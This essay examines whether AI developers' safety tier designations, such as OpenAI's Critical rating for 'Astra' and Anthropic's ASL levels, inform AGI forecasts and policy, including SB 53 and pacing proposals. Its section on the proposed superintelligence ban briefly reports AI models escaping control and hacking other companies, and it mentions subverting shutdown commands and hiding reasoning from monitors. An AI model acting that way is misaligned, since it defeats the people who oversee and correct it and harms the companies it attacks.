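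GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, set a record on the ECI, but it beat the previous record by only 1.2 points. Eight weeks of progress at 15 points a year would have added 2.3. The largest gain on the list was 3.2 points, by GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, and it did not coincide with any of the designations in the table. These gains are approximate because the margins of error for neighbouring records overlap, but they give no reason to think that a new tier coincides with an unusually large general advance.

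Progress was also rapid between designations. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 both had ASL-3 safeguards, but the time horizon of Anthropic's best model rose about ninefold from one to the other. This figure is rough because METR changed its method. Programmers also began to find AI agents much more useful in late 2025, after Anthropic released Opus 4.5, and that change came without a new tier.

Announcements have sometimes led the public trend and sometimes lagged it. In cybersecurity, benchmark scores rose first. The best score on Cybench, a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions, rose from 35% at the end of 2024 to 82% a year later. Opus 4.5 achieved the higher score, solving 32 of 39 tasks, before OpenAI treated any model as High. Forecasters who followed Cybench therefore had good warning of the designation.

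The announcement about Astra came almost four weeks before its benchmark scores. A METR time horizon would have taken longer still, because METR publishes them only for models that are already public and usually needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model.

### Where Astra ranked in general ability

At launch, Astra, the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, ranked fourth of the six models in OpenAI's own table of Artificial Analysis index scores, only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol. The top three were Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, all from Anthropic, whose main policy sets no cybersecurity threshold.

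Within a week, Artificial Analysis revised the index, bringing forward some changes it had planned for a later version, including harder command-line tasks for agents and a new test of business workflows. On the revised index, Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for first at 53, and Sol scored 47 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Astra's lead over Sol grew from 0.3 points to 6, although neither model had changed.

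The weights explain much of the new gap. Astra scored 19.2 points higher than Sol on the command-line tasks, which count for 10% of the index, so those tasks contributed 1.9 points. The workflow test contributed about 0.4. Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test was 51%, compared with 92% for Sol. That rate counts for 5% of the index, so the improvement added about two points. These three results account for more than four of the six points, and none comes from a test mainly about hacking.

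The better version for judging progress towards AGI depends on how a forecaster defines AGI. The revised index gives more weight to realistic work by agents, which suits OpenAI's definition based on economically valuable work. However, Astra scored about 45 Elo points lower than Sol on GDPval-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations. Elo ratings come from comparing pairs of answers, and on the usual scale a 45-point gap means graders would prefer Astra's work about 44% of the time. Astra took about half as many steps per task as Sol, so it may have stopped too early.

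Astra scored about 90 Elo points higher than Sol on AA-Briefcase, which simulates office projects lasting several weeks. That gap means graders would prefer Astra's work about 63% of the time. Astra also matched Fable 5.1's overall score at about 40% of the cost per task, a saving that an index of ability alone doesn't reflect.

Even the size of the jump in hacking depends on the test. From Sol to Astra, scores rose from 79.1% to 85.4% on SEC-Bench Pro and from 30.3% to 42.4% on ExploitGym. On SRE-Bench, which requires a model to work out how a program functions without its source code, they rose from 55.9% to 88%. The Critical designation was a fair summary of the strongest results, but it did not imply a large general lead over every other model, and OpenAI's model had no such lead on either version of the index.

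### What forecasters predicted about the tiers

Four of the eleven forecasting questions in the survey of 421 people that Epoch AI analysed concerned the risk ratings in OpenAI's framework at the time. AI Digest, which publishes explainers and forecasts about AI, ran the survey in the winter of 2024–25, according to its *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025).

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
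|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating rises from Low to Medium | 60% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's weapons rating rises from Medium to High | 30% chance | Yes |
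| OpenAI's autonomy rating rises from Low to Medium | 65% chance | Yes |
| OpenAI's persuasion rating rises from Medium to High | 40% chance | OpenAI removed the category |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, apart from the one about hacking, but the forecasts of OpenAI's ratings were less useful. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability given and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Perfect forecasts score 0. The median forecasts on the three ratings questions that AI Digest could settle score 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from giving every event a 50% chance. Three questions are far too few to measure anyone's skill, but forecasters who were good at predicting benchmarks had trouble with the ratings.

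This could mean that the ratings contained information missing from the trends. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much models could help people with biology. But a rating can also be hard to predict because it depends on a company's decisions. Epoch AI suspects that some respondents expected OpenAI to play down rising risks, so the designation may have corrected their view of the company's candour as well as of its models. Nobody could have predicted from a benchmark that OpenAI would drop persuasion, either.

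The survey asked what the ratings would be, but not what they implied about AGI. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the survey's questions, including those about OpenAI's ratings, on a public forecasting site.

For the following year, AI Digest worked with the AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* invites people to predict "benchmark scores, revenues, uplift, and public opinion", where "uplift" means how much AI speeds up programmers. That summary does not include safety ratings.

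### Why forecasters changed their timelines in 2026

People who publish detailed AGI timelines have usually explained what changed their minds, and safety tiers are not among their main reasons. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is a good test of this because OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High during that quarter. The update forecasts the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

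Their reasons included METR's new results, a shorter estimate of the doubling time, and the rapid growth of Anthropic's revenue. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one. They gave some weight to AI company researchers who expected automated research soon, but they did not cite the High rating.

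By the middle of the year, the AI Futures Project had become less satisfied with time horizons, because nobody knew what time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder or whether the trend would bend upwards. The group therefore added forecasts based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programming. The simplest version of the programming forecast assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the speed-up minus one doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

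In July, Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, reviewed seven kinds of evidence in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026): revenue, METR's time horizons, Anthropic's version of the ECI, AI's contribution to Anthropic's research, attempts to have AI run businesses, a mathematical discovery, and the cost of letting models think for longer. Overall, he moved his expected date for AGI about a year closer. None of the seven was a safety tier, but he recorded the episode before OpenAI's announcements about Astra, so it can't show how he would have treated a Critical rating.

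The evidence that most inclined Wiblin towards a later date came from an AI system managing a café in Stockholm. The system ordered 120 eggs although the café had no way to cook them, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Neither benchmarks of well-specified tasks nor the tests for dangerous abilities used in the safety tiers detect this weakness.

Cotra also relied on trends for her end-of-2026 forecasts. Her median forecasts were a METR time horizon of 24 hours, an ECI score of 169 and combined revenue of $110 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But she is the clearest exception to the general pattern, because she later based a short timeline on her view that Anthropic had crossed its AI research threshold.

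Forecasters use some of the evidence behind the tiers. Kokotajlo based his estimate of the programming speed-up partly on the staff survey that Anthropic considered when it assessed Claude Mythos Preview against that threshold. Wiblin discussed the jump in Anthropic's capability index, which was part of the same assessment, and thought the model's unusually large size might explain it. Neither cited Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos Preview was below the threshold. That is sensible if they can see the measurements, since a yes-or-no finding leaves out most of the detail.

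### What a designation can add

If a forecaster already knows a model's general score, a designation adds little evidence about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a released model scores 156 on the ECI, and the forecaster thinks the company's danger threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 150 to 170. That implies a 30% chance that the model has crossed it. If the company announces that it has, the forecaster learns that the threshold is between 150 and 156. The announcement doesn't change the model's score, but it matters for biosecurity or cybersecurity because the danger came at a lower level of general ability than the forecaster expected.

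A forecaster learns more from a designation when nobody outside the company has tested the model. Suppose the forecaster thinks an unreleased model is equally likely to score anywhere from 160 to 170, and knows that models tend to cross the threshold at 167. A designation narrows the range to 167–170 and raises the expected score from 165 to 168.5. At 15 points a year, that increase equals almost three months of progress.

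This second calculation assumes that dangerous ability follows the general index exactly. Hacking ability does not follow it that closely, as Astra's rank at launch showed, so the real gain would be smaller. It would also be temporary, because the forecaster could replace the estimate with a measured score as soon as the company released the model. For Astra, that took less than four weeks. The designation would be more useful if the company waited longer to release the model or never released it.

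Designations could also matter more when the public measures lack tasks difficult enough for the newest models. If METR's trend continued from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 4.3 months, the time horizon would have reached about 36 hours by the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical. That is more than twice the longest time horizon METR can measure reliably. METR's suite could not have shown whether Astra was on that trend or far above it, but OpenAI's expert trials could still show whether a model could break into a hardened browser.

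A designation is as uninformative as the saturated public benchmarks if the company's own danger tests have also become too easy, as some biology tests have. It helps most when the company has replaced the old tests with something harder, as OpenAI did for Astra in cybersecurity, and publishes what it found.

Anyone can use benchmark and task-length trends to follow progress between announcements, compare companies, and notice a slowdown as well as an acceleration. Epoch AI can add new benchmarks to its index and still compare new models with older ones. Developers can train their models to do well on particular benchmarks, but Epoch AI limits the effect by running some tests itself and using independent leaderboards. Outsiders have no similar check on a company's private trials.

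Companies' private evidence is likely to be most valuable when it concerns AI's ability to do AI research. If AI began to speed up a company's research, the company could see the change in its own experiments and unreleased models before the change appeared in a public index. A confirmed finding could then give forecasters a head start if the company announced it promptly.

Forecasters could test how much designations of unreleased models add by recording a predicted ECI score just before and just after each announcement, then comparing both predictions with the score the model eventually receives. If the second prediction were usually closer, the designations would be providing information that the trend lacks. Astra would have provided only one such comparison, so forecasters would need several more announcements to tell.

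## Tier announcements as arguments in law and policy

A government has good reason to regulate an AI model that can break into hospital computers now, even if AGI is fifty years away. People who cite a tier announcement in a policy debate may be arguing that the model is dangerous today, or that AGI is near and governments must act before it arrives. A Critical rating for hacking bears directly on the first claim, but it supports the second only to the extent that hacking ability is tied to general ability.

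The clearest cases of officials and campaigners citing tiers all make the first claim.

### Officials and campaigners who cited tiers

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill aimed at the largest models, and asked a group of experts for advice. Their final report, published in June 2025, cited AI companies' own ratings as evidence that the danger from biological weapons had grown. OpenAI had warned that its models were close to a High rating, and Anthropic that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards. The experts wanted developers to be more open about risks and testing, and their case didn't depend on when AGI might arrive.

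In February 2026, just after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and treated it as High in cybersecurity, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken California's new AI law. According to Fortune, the group said OpenAI had left out safeguards that its own framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. The dispute was about whether OpenAI had kept its commitment, so it hardly mattered that the designation was precautionary or how close the model was to AGI.

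OpenAI's discussions of Astra with officials and reporters also concerned hacking. In August 2026, a White House official said only that the company had told the administration it planned to delay the release. According to Axios, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research, told reporters on 1 September that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". She was describing what the model could do at the time, and neither statement shows that anyone in government drew a conclusion about AGI.

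### The proposed ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, two days after OpenAI rated Astra Critical. The press release from Sanders's Senate office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, doesn't mention Astra or any tier. Its main evidence is a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked other companies. One was the attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

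The release does quote the companies' safety policies, in which Meta promised to "stop development", OpenAI to "halt further development" and Anthropic to "pause the scaling" of models that outpace its safeguards. It leaves out that Meta and OpenAI had attached those promises to their highest tiers. It also accuses all three companies of doing nothing meaningful to keep their word, which is too sweeping because OpenAI had paused some training in August. The sponsors could have based a stronger accusation on the designation itself, because OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards, but released Astra without having published a finished standard.

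Sanders has relied on executives' remarks before. The first finding of the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill he drafted in March, cites warnings from "leading experts and industry leaders". The accompanying release from his Senate office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, quotes Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on slowing down. Sanders and his allies don't represent all of Congress, but they are among its strongest critics of AI companies. If they thought designations were good evidence that AGI was near, the bill and the release were obvious places to cite them.

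The bill addresses AGI more directly than any safety tier does. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways and gives two examples of dangerous capabilities that a new federal agency would require developers to remove. *Reason* reported in November that the bill also outlaws systems with listed "precursor" traits, a term the summary doesn't use.

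| Wording in the summary | Closest developer threshold | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matches or exceeds people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could "easily be modified" to do so | The AI research thresholds | A research threshold covers one kind of work |
| Could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity" | Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | Anthropic's threshold needs only moderate independence and subterfuge, and depends on how much access people give the system |
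| "Subverting shutdown commands" | No High or Critical level at OpenAI, which studies the undermining of safeguards as a research category | OpenAI can study this ability without assigning it a tier |
| "Conducting unauthorized cyberattacks" | OpenAI's High and Critical levels for cybersecurity | OpenAI rates what a model can do, while the summary describes something it does |

Under the first definition, "superintelligence" is roughly what other people call AGI. It may even require less, since "a broad range" of tasks can be fewer than most of them. If the bill became law, Greg Brockman's remark about the "AGI era" could therefore cause OpenAI more legal trouble than the Critical rating. An earlier Senate bill had a stricter definition, so a system could be superintelligent under the 2026 bill but not under the 2025 one. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation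 Act of 2025*, the earlier bill defined superintelligence as AI that works autonomously for long periods, equals or exceeds people in most domains, and could modify itself to escape human control.

Reason also reported that Casar now considers a narrower ban, on AI that improves itself, a priority for the next Congress. Such a ban would be much closer to the AI research thresholds than to the weapons or hacking ones.

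### What legal duties attach to

California passed SB 53, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. A company can calculate both figures before testing the model.

The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A model could do any of these and still be unable to do most jobs.

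Developers' tiers enter the law indirectly, through a requirement that large developers publish and follow a framework describing the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The Midas Project relied on this requirement. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. A more serious weakness is that companies can reduce their risk of a violation by promising less in their frameworks.

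New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that removed that bar and brought the bill close to California's law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals from June 2026, says both states already require published safety frameworks and system cards.

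Much of the debate in California was about computing power. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A capability tier avoids this problem because it depends on what a model can do. But a model's tier isn't known until it has been tested, and at present the developer usually does the testing, so regulators mostly have to trust the result. Regulators can check computing power, although it is a cruder measure of danger.

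OpenAI covers its legal duties in the Frontier Governance Framework, which is separate from its main tiers. Those tiers belong to the older Preparedness Framework, under which OpenAI rated Astra Critical. That framework includes practices that OpenAI described as going "beyond current legal requirements", so OpenAI treats the better-known label as less closely tied to the law.

| Law or proposal | What brings a company or model under it | Role of the developer's own tiers | Role of AGI |
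|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training compute, plus revenue for the heaviest duties | The company must follow the thresholds it publishes | None |
| New York, RAISE Act as signed | Close to California's | Close to California's | None |
| European Union, AI Act and code of practice | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | The code has companies define their own tiers | None |
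| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | More than 10^25 operations, plus high AI revenue or research spending | Published in a safety framework | None |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ability compared with people, or ability to disempower them | None in the summary | Central, under another name |

The financial tests in Anthropic's proposal were $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei's accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argued from the general speed of progress. He wrote that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but by June 2026 were doing most of the programming at the biggest AI companies. This is closer to arguing that AI is moving fast and action is needed now, but the evidence is ordinary programming work, which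 no weapons or hacking tier measures.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei first called for slower development in September 2026. Writing on his own site, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, summarises them:

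- Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- The government or licensed outsiders would test models and could block both release and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
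- A model that crossed a capability threshold could not go ahead without matching gains in safety and security.

The last rule closely resembles the companies' own tiers, but an outside body could decide when it applied. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei suggested giving this power to a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Amodei also considered limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, but preferred pauses in training because they give companies a reason to develop better safeguards.

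The argument for the waiting period is based on AI research automation. Amodei said models could not yet build their successors without people but might be "capable of it in the near future", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This is a narrower forecast than one of AGI. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), published by the news site The Next Web, connected the plan with a tier, noting that it came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own AI research threshold. Amodei's reason for the wait, quoted in *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026), is that a delay stops a new model from immediately improving the next one and gives researchers time to study it. That reason would hold even without Anthropic's finding that it had met the threshold.

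Anthropic has begun a voluntary wait of 14 days, and Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), a critic who wants companies to stop altogether, supposes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that self-improvement might need six more generations of models to reach the most dangerous levels. Six voluntary waits would add up to 84 days, and six legally required ones to 360 to 540 days, or roughly 12 to 18 months. Both totals overstate the delay if a company would have spent part of each wait testing the model anyway.

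Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models because its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough. The release pause addresses a present danger and would make sense even if AI research automation were decades away.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

The same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, a proposal by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman that calls for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed each limit.

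OpenAI favours perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a measure of progress. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes the company calling it the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is 1 divided by the average (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gives each one a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

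OpenAI is proposing the kind of general scale that people sometimes mistake the safety tiers for. Companies could use it to compare their models if they agreed on the text and on how to count its units. But it is a poor measure of how far a model exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models predicted the next word better than people did, and nobody would have called those models superintelligent. OpenAI would still have to decide which scores correspond to which abilities.

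Perplexity would not settle the first limit anyway, because OpenAI wants it to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is separate from both general ability and the weapons and hacking tiers, since a model well short of AGI could hide its reasoning and a very capable one might remain easy to monitor. As Constantin points out, OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

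OpenAI had earlier put more emphasis on automated research. In a June 2026 post, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, it predicted that "AI doing AI research" would come to determine the pace of progress. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies made a similar case in July, asking the US government to help develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Members of the AI Futures Project took up this request in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), where "pacing" means controlling when AI above a specified level of capability is developed. A pacing law would need a measure of capability that regulators could apply to every company, and the companies' current tiers don't provide one.

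### The case against building law on tiers

Companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and announce the results. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. He points out that Amodei was proposing rules while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Karpf takes Amodei's concern seriously but thinks Amodei already has too much power.

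A law that attached heavy duties to a company's own designation would also change how the company designates models. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model required it, partly because the burden of caution was manageable. If the same label had legally barred release, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to demand more evidence first. Precautionary announcements might then stop, and the public would lose a useful warning.

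Raising alarm also carries a risk. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's June proposals would bring new accusations of using frightening scenarios as marketing, or of seeking rules that would lock in Anthropic's lead. Some of the reaction to his September essay was worse. Parekh writes that several technology executives agreed with him within hours, but then "Washington called it a hoax".

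These are good reasons not to let a company's own tier trigger a duty, but weaker reasons to ignore the evidence behind that tier. If a model has broken into a hardened browser, an independent tester can try to repeat the result, whatever the company calls it. Amodei's plan for outside testers with the power to block a model addresses much of Karpf's complaint, provided the companies don't choose the testers. Designations could also help show in court that a company knew about a danger before its model caused harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that following safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

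Supporters of regulation don't need to appeal to AGI either. What models can already do justifies rules for testing them, protecting their weights and reporting incidents, and these rules would be worth having even if progress stopped tomorrow. A ban on superintelligence, or a waiting period to prevent runaway self-improvement, requires a view about the future. The more a measure would restrict or delay development, the more confident its supporters need to be in that view. A two-week wait is short enough to be worthwhile even if the danger is unlikely, while an indefinite pause on advanced AI needs a much stronger case. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

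The details are hard even for people who agree on the aim. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing would involve. He expects governments to try it anyway and worries that they will rush into a flawed version unless someone works out a better one first.

### When an AGI claim rests on "cannot rule out"

In May 2025, a campaigner could have told a legislative committee that Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give serious help with weapons, and that someone independent should check. That would still have been right eighteen months later, when Anthropic had not yet announced whether the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards. If the campaigner had instead said that ASL-3 showed AGI was near, an opponent could have replied that they had not even shown the model was dangerous, let alone that it was a step towards AGI.

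In the earlier biology example, which uses invented numbers, about 17% of precautionary designations are false alarms. A campaigner who cited three of them would have a 44% chance of citing at least one false alarm, if the companies' mistakes were unrelated. A claim about when AGI will arrive is much less reliable. Even after a designation, the forecaster in that example gives AGI only a 33% chance of arriving by the chosen date, so a campaigner who promised it by then would probably be wrong.

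If legislators are told that ASL-3 means AGI is close and AGI does not arrive, they may discount the next announcement, even if it is a confirmed finding that a model can break into well-defended systems. People who want governments to take that danger seriously therefore have a practical reason to leave AGI out of the argument and to say whether the company has confirmed the ability or only failed to rule it out.
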